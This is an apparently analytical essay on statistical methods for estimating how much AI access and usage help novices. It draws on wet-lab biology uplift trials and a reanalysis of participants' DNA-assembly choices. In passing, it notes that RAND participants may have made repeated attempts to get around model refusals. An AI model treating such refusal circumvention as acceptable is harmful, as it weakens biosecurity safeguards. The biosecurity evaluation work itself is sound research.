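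A more informative mediator is a particular kind of use, such as asking for step-by-step instructions. The mediated effect is then what the instructions add, and the direct effect is what the model would add if nobody asked for them, perhaps by explaining concepts or finding mistakes. People in the control arm cannot ask a model for instructions, so researchers still cannot estimate what asking would do for someone without access. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (Sales and Pane, 2018) had to modify the usual methods because hints in tutoring software posed the same problem. Researchers can avoid this problem with mediators that are possible in both arms, such as writing a plan before starting work.

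Imai and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate the average mediated effect if access is as good as random and, among people with the same access and baseline traits, the mediator is as good as random too. This assumption is called sequential ignorability, and randomizing access secures only the first part. In an experiment they reanalyze, researchers showed 136 students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue, and the other presented it as a threat to public order. The researchers thought the report changed students' tolerance of the rally by changing how much they cared about public order. But they had randomized only the reports, so a student's political ideology could have influenced both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan.

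The same thing can happen in the invented trial. Suppose 30 of the 50 skilled people in the AI arm ask for step-by-step instructions, compared with 10 of the 50 unskilled, and that the instructions are useless. The people who ask succeed 60% of the time and the rest 43%, because more of those who ask are skilled. If a researcher assumes the arm's success rate would have been 43% had nobody asked, and compares that with the actual rate of 50%, they will attribute about 7 of the 10 points to the instructions. Adjusting for skill correctly reduces this to zero. Adjusting for a pretest that classifies 80% of people correctly still attributes more than 4 points to the instructions.

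Adjusting for events during the trial, such as a participant's cells dying, is as risky in mediation analysis as in comparisons of heavy and light users. Imai and colleagues point out that if researchers need to adjust for something that access to the AI changed, they cannot identify the mediated effect without an additional assumption.

### Comparing people by how they would use the model

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification, which groups people by what they would do under each assignment. Someone who would become a heavy user if given the model belongs to the heavy-user group even if assigned to the control arm. Assignment cannot change a person's group, so the groups play the same role as a baseline trait, as *Hard, harder, hardest* puts it for medical trials.

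Researchers still have to estimate how the hidden would-be heavy users in the control arm did. Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, explain the usual approach with a tutoring program in which some students choose to attend a second weekly session. First, researchers use baseline traits to predict heavy use among people in the treatment arm. Then they apply the same prediction to the control arm, which works because randomization made the arms alike. Each person in the control arm gets a probability of being a would-be heavy user, called a principal score and written π. The researchers then weight the control arm by those probabilities:

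gain of heavy users = average outcome of heavy users in the AI arm − (sum of π × outcome in the control arm) ÷ (sum of π in the control arm)

In the invented trial, π is 0.2 for skilled people and 0.8 for unskilled people. The weighted success rate in the control arm is (50 × 0.2 × 60% + 50 × 0.8 × 20%) ÷ 50, or 28%, for heavy users. With the weights reversed, it is 52% for light users. These are the rates the two groups would have had without the model, so the method correctly estimates a gain of 10 points for each group.

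It worked because skill was the only thing that distinguished heavy from light users. The general assumption, called principal ignorability, is that among people with the same baseline traits, would-be heavy and light users would do equally well without the model. *GEEPERs* (2022) calls this assumption strong and restrictive. With the pretest that classifies 80% of people correctly, heavy users would seem to gain about 2 points and light users about 18. Unmeasured motivation could bias the estimates in the other direction, because would-be heavy users might also have worked harder without a model. Researchers can test whether the traits they measured explain the outcomes of heavy and light users in the AI arm, but, as Feller and colleagues note, this does not show whether the assumption holds in the control arm, where they need it.

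Statisticians disagree about whether such effects are worth estimating. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that they concern an unknown set of people and depend on assumptions that no real experiment could falsify. In the Pennsylvania panel discussion, Tchetgen Tchetgen added that researchers do not know who these people will be in the next population, and that behavior often changes once a trial's results come out. Another panelist, Devan Mehrotra, defended the method, which his team had specified in advance for the main analysis of a major HIV vaccine trial. The objection seems stronger for AI than for vaccines, since a redesigned chat window or a new model could turn light users into heavy ones. It can also be hard to decide how much use counts as heavy. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes a similar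 difficulty in trials of online health programs, where completing a program can be hard to define.

Researchers can avoid assuming principal ignorability by grouping people by predicted use instead of actual use. They predict each person's use from baseline traits, label everyone above a cutoff a likely heavy user, and compare the AI and control arms within that group. The comparison keeps the benefit of randomization because the group depends only on traits people had beforehand. But Feller and colleagues show that it measures the effect on people *predicted* to be heavy users, which can differ from the effect on actual heavy users. Suppose access helped skilled people by 15 points and unskilled people by 5. If the likely heavy users were all unskilled but the actual heavy users were 10 skilled and 40 unskilled people, the method would find a gain of 5 points, while actual heavy users gained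 7 on average. The method is a moderator test that combines several traits into one, and it needs as many participants as any other moderator test.

Predictions bring a further problem if researchers fit them to the same people they later compare. Some researchers use the control arm to predict how well people would do without a treatment, then report the treatment's effect separately for people with low and high predictions. Abadie, Chingos and West (2018) found in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* that this can cause substantial bias. People in the control arm who do badly through bad luck lower the predictions for themselves and for people with similar traits. The group with low predictions therefore contains too many unlucky people from the control arm but not from the treatment arm, so the treatment appears to help that group more than it does.

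The same problem can arise with predicted use, which researchers estimate by fitting a model to data from the AI arm. If someone's cells die through bad luck and they send 200 prompts because of it, the fitted model will tend to predict heavier use for that person. Unlucky people in the AI arm then end up among the likely heavy users, but equally unlucky people in the control arm do not, so the AI looks less helpful for that group than it is. The risk is greatest when researchers have many baseline traits and few participants.

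Researchers can fix this by keeping each person's own data out of their prediction. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, describes two ways to do this for predicted outcomes. In the leave-one-out method, researchers predict each control-arm participant's outcome from a model fitted to everyone else in that arm. In repeated split-sample estimation, they fit the model on part of the control arm, use the rest to estimate the effect, and average the results over many splits. Split samples did best in simulations by Abadie and colleagues. To predict use, researchers would split the AI arm instead.

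Sales and Pane applied several methods to the same usage data and got results that seem to conflict. The data came from a trial of algebra software in which high school students in the second year scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the control group. The software logged every hint request. Students who know algebra rarely need hints, so Sales and Pane looked only at problems where a student had asked for a hint or made a mistake, and calculated the share where the student had asked for a hint. They had logs for 2,108 students, and the control group had 2,918. Requesting hints appeared to do harm when they matched students who used many hints with similar students who used few, and when they ran a mediation analysis. But principal stratification suggested that students who requested more hints may have gained more from the software.

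Both results could be right. Struggling students may have gained the most from the software as a whole and also asked for the most hints, even if they would have learned more by asking for fewer. A school choosing which students should get the software would use the principal stratification result, and a programmer deciding how freely to offer hints would use the other.

### Estimating each person's gain

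These methods estimate averages for groups. To estimate an individual's gain, researchers need to observe that person working several times with the model and several times without it. In a crossover trial, everyone works under both conditions in random order. In task-level randomization, which METR used in a trial with programmers, researchers randomly decide whether a person may use AI on each task. A person's estimated gain is their average result on tasks with AI minus their average on tasks without it.

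With few tasks, much of the difference between people's estimated gains is luck. Suppose each of the 100 people does 10 tasks with the model and 10 without, with the same chances of success as before. For one person the sampling variance of the estimated gain is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ 10

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without the model. This is (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 10, or 0.045, for a skilled person and 0.037 for an unskilled one, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Everyone's true gain is 10 points, yet almost a quarter of the people would appear to do worse with the model. A chart of the 100 estimates would seem to show big winners and losers where none exist.

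Researchers can subtract the noise:

variance of true gains = variance of estimated gains − average sampling variance

If the estimated gains had a standard deviation of 25 points instead of the 20 expected from noise alone, the variance of true gains would be 625 − 400 = 225, so their standard deviation would be 15 points. This figure would help distinguish equal gains for everyone from large gains for a few, but a trial that gives each person a single task cannot produce it. It also indicates how much to trust one person's estimate. Only 225 ÷ 625, or 36%, of the variance in the estimates comes from true differences between people, so if the average gain is 10 points, the best guess for someone with an estimated gain of 60 is 10 + 0.36 × 50 = 28 points.

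Personal gains are a better measure to compare with usage than raw success, because each person serves as their own control. In the invented trial, heavy and light users would both show an average gain of 10 points, even if the researchers had never measured skill. But if heavy users did gain more, the cause could still be another trait, such as a talent for spotting bad advice. Researchers should also measure skill separately from the tasks used to calculate gains. Someone who had bad luck on the tasks without AI will seem both less skilled and more helped by the model, so comparing gains with those scores will suggest that weaker people gain more even when they don't.

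The main assumption is that work on one task does not affect the next. If people learn a technique from the model and later use it without the model, their results without AI improve and the estimated gain is too small. This may matter little for some work. In the trial by Wiles and colleagues, consultants were no better at technical questions once they no longer had ChatGPT. In laboratory work, however, people who learn how to keep cells alive carry that skill into later tasks, and an eight-week project is too short for twenty repetitions.

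### Randomizing how people use the model

Researchers can test whether a way of using the model causes gains by giving everyone access and randomizing how they use it. For a random half of participants, they might provide training in asking for step-by-step instructions, supply ready-made prompts, or change the interface so that the model explains before it answers. Sales and Pane describe two experiments of this kind with tutoring software. In one, students who could request hints finished a lesson faster than students who could not, but the researchers detected no effect on learning. In the other, students with hints and immediate error messages learned more than students with neither, but the researchers could not tell which feature had helped because students received both together.

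A change to an interface often affects several behaviors at once. If researchers limit some people to 20 messages but not others, the people with the limit may also write longer messages and think more before sending them. The experiment then measures the overall effect of the limit, not just the effect of sending fewer messages. Still, randomly assigning several limits, such as 5, 20 and 100 messages, would come much closer to a dose-response curve than any analysis of freely chosen use, because the groups would contain similar people.

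Training only encourages a way of working, and some people will ignore it. Suppose it raises the share of people who ask for instructions from 40% to 70%, and the success rate from 50% to 53%. Dividing the 3-point gain in success by the 30-point increase in asking gives an effect of 10 points among the people the training persuaded to ask. This estimate also relies on the exclusion restriction, which is doubtful because a good training session will probably teach people other things as well. The 3-point effect of the training itself does not need that assumption, and it is more useful to a manager deciding whether to run the course.

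Where researchers cannot randomize how people use the model, they can at least work out how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain their result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Imai and colleagues consider it essential in mediation analysis, because nobody can test sequential ignorability directly, even in a randomized experiment. In the simplest case, an unmeasured trait that people either have or lack creates a false gap of

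difference in how common the trait is among heavy and light users × effect of the trait on success

In the invented trial, 20% of heavy users and 80% of light users are skilled, and skill raises success by 40 points, so the false gap is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. Suppose that in a real trial, heavy users succeeded 12 points more often than light users after researchers adjusted for everything they measured. A hidden trait that raises success by 40 points could account for the whole gap if it were 30 percentage points more common among heavy users. If the trait raised success by only 20 points, it would have to be 60 percentage points more common. Researchers can compare these figures with those for the traits they measured. For example, if prior laboratory experience raises success by only 10 points, a hidden trait with four times that effect is not very plausible. The calculation covers traits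 people had before the trial, but not events during it, such as getting stuck.

The table lists common claims about AI use with the design that each one needs.

| Claim | Design | What researchers must also assume or ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Access helps on average | Random access, comparing everyone as assigned | People in one arm do not affect results in the other |
| Skilled people gain more than unskilled people | Random access, skill measured beforehand, interaction test | A sample at least several times larger, unless the gains differ greatly |
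| People who open the model gain 12.5 points | Random access and a record of who opened it | Access affects results only through use |
| People likely to be heavy users gain more | Random access, use predicted from baseline traits | No person's own data affect their prediction |
| Actual heavy users gain more than light users | Random access, control arm weighted by principal scores | With equal baseline traits, both would do equally well without the model |
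| Some people gain much more than others | Many tasks per person, each randomly with or without AI | Little carryover between tasks, and sampling noise subtracted |
| Asking more questions produces more gain | Several randomly assigned limits or levels of use | The limits change little except the number of questions |
| Step-by-step instructions produce part of the gain | Random access, and random availability of instructions among people with access | Removing instructions changes nothing else about the model |
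| Training people to ask for instructions helps | Random training among people with access | Nothing further, if the claim is about the training as a whole |

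## Counts of AI use in laboratory biology trials

In the laboratory, a model can only give advice and participants still have to do the work by hand, so more prompts may bring less benefit there than in writing or programming. The Active Site trial is the largest to have logged how novices used AI in a laboratory and compared the logs with their results. It found no clear link between the amount of use and success. Its researchers took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use produces more gain, but the evidence for that conclusion is weak.

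### The Active Site trial

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and the rules excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, gave them no training on the equipment, and let them try each task as often as they liked.

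Everyone took a four-hour course on language models before randomization, so the course cannot explain a difference between the arms. It covered writing prompts, using image tools and dealing with false answers, but used no examples from the study's tasks. The AI arm could then use the web and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had no safety filters to block biology questions. Participants could use the models only on the study's devices during sessions, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. If they followed these rules, the logs should cover nearly all of their AI use.

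The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) achieved. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results, and their median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists among them were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

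With so few successes, the trial could rule out only large effects. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The results for single tasks look better for the models. According to Active Site, the AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks:

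| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers included all participants. However, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and that difference was statistically significant.

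Hong and colleagues then divided every task except liquid measurement into steps, 22 in all, and found that a larger share of the AI arm completed 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few extra people who get far into a task can put the AI arm ahead on every step. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access helped people get further. Another analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the low success rates, pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access probably helped a little, but the trial does not rule out that it made no difference.

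### How much participants used the models

People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Individual use ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the whole trial. The definition of engagement did not distinguish light users from heavy ones, because it counted anyone with at least one recorded interaction as having engaged with the assigned resources.

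About 60% of participants in the AI arm uploaded at least one image for a model to analyze. This count excludes uploads to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so some of the other 40% may have uploaded images to Claude.

The AI arm spent more time with language models than on any single website and made fewer web searches than the control arm. The models therefore partly replaced other sources of help.

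Participants in both arms still watched many videos, and both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants in the AI arm could choose among several models, so those who found AI helpful may have divided their answers among them. YouTube's lead therefore doesn't show that they found it more helpful than AI overall.

### Whether heavier users did better

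Hong and colleagues tested whether tokens used per session or total images uploaded predicted a participant's success at cell culture. They reported the results as odds ratios per standard deviation of use. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so the AI arm's 69% success rate corresponds to odds of 2.2. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the odds of success did not change with use.

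| Measure of use | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Success rate for a person one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73) | 75% (61% to 86%) |
| Images uploaded | 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) | 68% (57% to 77%) |

The last column applies each odds ratio to a person who would otherwise have had the arm's average success rate of 69%.

Participants who used more tokens did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues write that participants who used the models more did not perform better, but a result with such a wide interval is little evidence for this. If the true odds ratio were 1.39, an analysis with this much uncertainty would find a significant result only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of finding one, the true odds ratio would have to be about 2.6, enough to raise a person's success rate from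 69% to 85%.

Access to the models multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by an estimated 1.8. Among people with access, the estimated odds for someone one standard deviation above average in tokens were 1.39², or about 1.9, times the odds for someone one standard deviation below. The estimated gap between heavy and light users is therefore about as large as the estimated effect of having AI. The gap could easily be due to chance, but it is odd to cite it as evidence against a dose-response relationship.

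The token measure also fits the outcome badly because it apparently covers every task over the whole trial, while the outcome is success at cell culture alone. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31. Questions they asked a model after that still counted toward their average, although the answers could not have helped them succeed. Someone who grew cells with little help and then spent August asking about DNA would appear in the analysis as a heavy user who succeeded at cell culture.

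The analysis covered only cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For example, about a dozen people in the AI arm completed DNA assembly. More AI use could well have a different effect there, since asking more questions may have meant collecting more bad advice. Finding no effect in cell culture would therefore be weak evidence about DNA assembly.

Unlike most of the trial's subgroup analyses, the usage tests were not in the statistical plan. This is less concerning for a null result than for a positive one, but the choice of measure still matters because the researchers also had prompt counts and hours spent using the models, and either might have given a different result.

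Even a precise result would not have established causation. For instance, people with dying cells had more reason to upload photographs of them, which could hide a benefit from uploading.

### Who gained from access

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI access on cell culture varied with four participant characteristics. For each characteristic, they estimated an odds ratio for success in each arm, then divided the AI arm's ratio by the control arm's. A result below 1 means that people with more of the characteristic gained less from access.

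| Characteristic | Odds ratio, control arm | Odds ratio, AI arm | Ratio (95% interval) | P for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with language models | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning score | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

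None of the interactions was significant, but a trial of this size could have detected only very large ones. The intervals for biology experience and reasoning are wide enough that the gain from AI could shrink by more than half or grow by more than a third with each standard deviation increase in either measure.

The odds ratios linking reasoning scores to success were almost the same in the two arms (1.95 and 1.84), but the association was statistically significant only in the control arm. This difference in significance does not show that AI made reasoning ability matter less.

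Only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which was given at the end of the study. Eight weeks of laboratory work probably did not change anyone's reasoning ability much, but it could have affected how hard people tried on the test. The missing scores are probably a bigger problem, since people who leave a trial early tend to differ from those who stay. Average scores in the two arms were within about a point of each other, which is somewhat reassuring.

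The timing of the other measures was not ideal either. The researchers collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had worked in their assigned arms for several days. This delay shouldn't affect answers about past laboratory work, but it could affect answers about experience with language models. YouTube searches are an even weaker candidate because participants made them after randomization.

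### Explanations for the modest results

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, yet they helped novices little in the trial. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, points out in his essay for METR that such trials measure the combined effect of the model's capability and the participants' ability to use it, so a small gain could mean that either is poor. He thinks trials may underestimate what AI could do for people outside a study, who have longer to learn how to use it and may have better tools built on the models. The shortfall between what a model achieves alone and what people achieve with it is called the elicitation gap.

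Weak prompting is one possible explanation for the trial's results. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may have needed more skill than they gained from the four-hour course and the trial. Novices may also not know which follow-up questions to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Righetti suggests that the 40% who uploaded no images, for example, may have been slow to make the best use of the models, but adds that we would need more data to know whether uploading images helps.

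If prompting were the main obstacle, people with more experience of language models should have gained more from access, but the estimate is in the opposite direction. The interval's upper end is 1.16, so a large advantage for experienced users looks unlikely, at least on this task. This is only modest evidence against the prompting explanation, because experience was self-reported, the course may have evened out differences, and people can use a chatbot every day without learning to ask it good questions about cells.

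Another possibility is that the models weren't good enough. People in the AI arm first requested DNA assembly materials sooner than those in the control arm, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, so the models seem to have helped them start but not choose correctly. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models also performed poorly on low-quality prompts, so the two explanations overlap.

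The third explanation is that text is a poor way to teach laboratory skills that people normally learn through practice, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye. Researchers call these skills tacit knowledge. The popularity of YouTube in both arms fits this explanation. But cell culture depends heavily on such skills, and it went much better than the researchers expected, even in the control arm. It was also the core task where the AI arm had its largest lead in percentage points. DNA assembly, where the models gave no advantage in final success, includes a lot of work that people can do at a computer.

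Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. A different interface might help with skills that are hard to describe in text. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports on LabOS, a system that guides people through laboratory work. After a week of training with it, junior scientists got results on one procedure that a professor involved in the project could not distinguish from experts' results. This is encouraging, but the reported comparison did not include similar beginners who learned the procedure another way.

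Each of these explanations could produce a flat relationship between use and success, so we can't use token counts to choose between them. Long conversations won't help much if participants ask poor questions, if the models give wrong answers, or if the skill is hard to put into words. An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If prompting is the problem, a randomly chosen group with much more training in it should do better with the same models. If the models are the problem, participants with newer ones should do better with the same training. If text is the problem, presenting the same advice as a demonstration should help.

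Participants' own opinions add a little evidence. Between weeks 2 and 8, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. The two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than the general difficulty of the work. This seems plausible, since only the people who had used the models lost confidence in them.

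Participants' confidence could have fallen because of poor models or poor prompting, since someone who gets vague answers to vague questions will also be disappointed. The tasks also changed, so participants may have been judging the models on easier work in week 2 and on DNA assembly in week 8. Nobody in the AI arm could see how they would have done without AI, so a person could lose confidence in a model that was helping.

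### The Los Alamos pilot and earlier studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a wet laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. They had two attempts at a three-day task, which was to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, three people in the AI group and one in the control group completed all three days on the first attempt. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the control group.

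The report gives no counts of prompts, tokens or time, and does not relate use to success. Five users would have been far too few to do so, because a correlation among five people has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. That was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people have trouble, but it means that a prompt count would partly have measured how much help the staff gave.

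The pilot's observations are more useful than its numbers. While preparing the study, the researchers had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, and people found the interface distracting and went back to text. The o1 model largely solved those problems, but participants said that reading its overly detailed answers slowed them down. Heavy use, measured in tokens or minutes, can therefore hinder people as well as help them. The researchers recommend that future studies record the number and type of mistakes at each stage of the work, which would show more about how AI helps than a single pass-or-fail result.

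Before these trials, studies of biological uplift mostly gave people written tasks. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating biological threats, and half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a RAND study, also from 2024, 36 people planned hypothetical biological attacks. Compared with plans made using the internet alone, those made with one model scored slightly lower on average and those made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

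Both studies were designed to compare people with and without a model, and neither established that participants who used it more did better. With 50 users, OpenAI's study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.39 and could easily have missed a weaker one. Combining experts with students would also have made any correlation hard to interpret. RAND's participants worked in teams of three, which left only about a dozen plans to compare. Prompt counts are also hard to compare between the studies, because OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, while RAND's used public versions that sometimes refused to answer. A high prompt count in the RAND study could reflect repeated attempts to get around refusals.

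No other laboratory trial published in 2026 appears to have linked counts of AI use to results. Repeating the Active Site trial with the same size and main outcome might not show this link much more clearly. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed at all three core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That would be about five people, too few to compare heavy and light users, although the forecasters may be underestimating newer models. Progress through individual steps would provide far more data. Researchers could then compare progress on each step with only what the participant had asked before reaching it.

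## Transcripts from the 2025 wet-lab trial

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and RAND, a policy research organization, published an analysis of transcripts from the Active Site trial. They wanted to find out whether participants got bad advice or carried out good advice badly. The transcripts came from DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI arm did worse than the control arm. Twelve of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded at it, compared with 14 of the 76 in the control arm.

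Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes the reanalysis on why it matters for biosecurity whether the barrier was tacit knowledge or bad advice. Better models will remove the barrier if it was bad advice, but if tacit knowledge really is an insurmountable barrier, the field should focus more on insider threats and on AI agents that misuse contract or cloud laboratories.

### A step with a checkable answer

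Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed participants' timelines from the study's metadata and analyzed their conversations with the models. Timelines are useful because an answer that arrives after a participant has finished the work cannot have affected it.

The researchers began with a part of the task that people do entirely at a computer. Participants received the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and had to work out which would combine into two target products, and by which method. They had to get this right to succeed in the laboratory. The researchers also expected a model with enough context to solve the problem, and they could check participants' choices fairly easily in the laboratory notebooks.

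The sequence-analysis problem has a known solution, so researchers can judge the advice without relying on an expert's opinion. By contrast, experts might well disagree about advice on judging the health of cells by eye. But errors in analyzing sequences are a poor guide to the quality of the models' advice on tasks such as cell culture.

### Recoding the outcome from notebooks

Hong and colleagues recorded whether participants requested the correct materials. In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials, and 56 of them made requests that counted as correct. Only 12 of those 56 people (21%) succeeded, so the other 44 seem to have failed at the hands-on work.

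Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, including some wrong ones. This was a sensible precaution for people who weren't sure, so a correct request did not show that they knew which fragments to use. The notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded each person by the fragments they used in their last assembly attempt before they gave up or ran out of time.

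| Result for the 77 people in the AI arm | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right fragments but the wrong method | Not coded | 4 |
| Chose correctly but failed at the hands-on work | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 33 people had used the right fragments, and 29 of them had also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the original rate.

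After the recoding, missing manual skill looks like a much smaller part of the explanation. It had seemed to account for 44 of the 65 failures in the AI arm, but now it could account for at most 17 of the last attempts. It is still part of the explanation, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that model mistakes may partly explain the low uplift.

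The trial's results support them without relying on the notebooks. Hong and colleagues report that 22 people in the AI arm (28.6%) made at least one of the two products with few or no errors in its sequence. These people could evidently do most of the laboratory work, and they make up more than a third of the 60 who requested materials.

### How far to trust the 41%

The 29 people with a workable plan are a selected group. Someone who compares 17 sequences carefully may also be careful with a pipette, so the others might have done worse at the hands-on work even with the right fragments. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how the others would have done, and say the success rate at this stage could be "as high as 41%."

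The hands-on success rate among the 60 could have been as low as 20% (12 of 60), if all 31 people with an unworkable plan would have failed even with a workable one, or as high as 72% (43 of 60), if all 31 would have succeeded. The 41% figure assumes that they would have done exactly as well as the other 29. A rate between 20% and 41% seems most plausible, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable on average. The 41% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 29 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

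Coding the last attempt also tends to raise the success rate. People who succeed have no reason to try again, so their last attempt always used the right fragments, but people who fail may change their plan. Participants could get sequencing results for their products within a day, and someone with a disappointing result might have blamed the fragments when the problem was poor technique. If that person then switched to the wrong fragments, the recoding counts them as having chosen badly. If ten of the 31 did this, the success rate among everyone who ever tried a workable plan would be 12 out of 39, or 31%.

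The rule can also exaggerate the role of manual skill. A participant who followed bad advice for five weeks and corrected the plan two days before the end would count as a hands-on failure, even though they mainly lacked time. Coding every attempt, instead of only the last, would show how often each of these cases occurred.

If the 41% is right and good advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, about 25 of them would have succeeded at DNA assembly, raising the AI arm's success rate on that task from 16% to 32%. But only four people in the AI arm completed all three core tasks. If that number had also doubled, to about eight, the rate would have been roughly 10%, and the researchers had planned the trial around a success rate of 40%. Bad advice about fragments could therefore explain the disappointing result in DNA assembly, but only a small part of the gap between what the researchers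 expected from AI and what they found.

### Why the control arm's mistakes matter

The recoded counts above cover only the AI arm, so they cannot by themselves explain why that arm did no better than the control arm, where people had the same 17 fragments but no model and surely made mistakes too. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original coding, which also counted requests that included wrong fragments.

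The table shows three hypothetical results of recoding the control arm in the same way. In each case, 14 people in the control arm succeed, as in the trial.

| People in the control arm with a workable plan | Share of them who succeeded | Comparison with the AI arm (29 people, 41%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | The AI arm planned better but did worse at the hands-on work |
| 29 | 48% | The arms planned about equally well |
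| 40 | 35% | The AI arm planned worse but did better at the hands-on work |

Bad advice would explain the lack of uplift only in the last case. If 40 people in the AI arm had also had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, that arm would have had about 17 successes, compared with 14 in the control arm. In the first case, the models would have improved people's choices overall, despite the wrong answers in the transcripts.

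The success rates in the middle column compare selected groups, so they have the same problems as any analysis of later steps. But comparing the share of everyone assigned to each arm who had a workable plan preserves the randomization. Recoding the control arm would therefore give a sound estimate of how access to the models affected the choice of fragments, although the arms would have to differ by about 16 percentage points to reach statistical significance.

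Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI arm was ahead at every stage of DNA assembly except the last. In the AI arm, 22 people made at least one product and 12 made both, compared with 18 and 14 in the control arm. This could be because the models often gave correct advice for one product and wrong advice for the other. It could also be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

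### Whether participants acted on the advice

Participants who got a wrong answer may have ignored it and chosen their fragments after watching a video. They might also have made the same mistake without the model.

Researchers need to match the model's advice to each participant's actions. If a model recommended a wrong set of fragments and the participant used exactly that set an hour later, the participant probably followed the advice. This is not conclusive, because some wrong fragments may look right to novices and models alike. If people in the control arm, who had no model, chose the same wrong fragments just as often, the advice probably made little difference.

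Participants can also influence the model's advice. A participant may ask whether a certain fragment is the right one, and the model may agree even when the fragment is wrong. The transcript then contains wrong advice that started with the participant's own idea. Researchers should therefore code what the participant proposed before the model answered, as well as what the model recommended.

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the participant caused a wrong answer. A model cannot choose among 17 fragments if the participant pastes in only five of the sequences. A more skilled participant would have included all 17, though a better model might have detected that some were missing and requested them.

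### Replaying prompts to newer models

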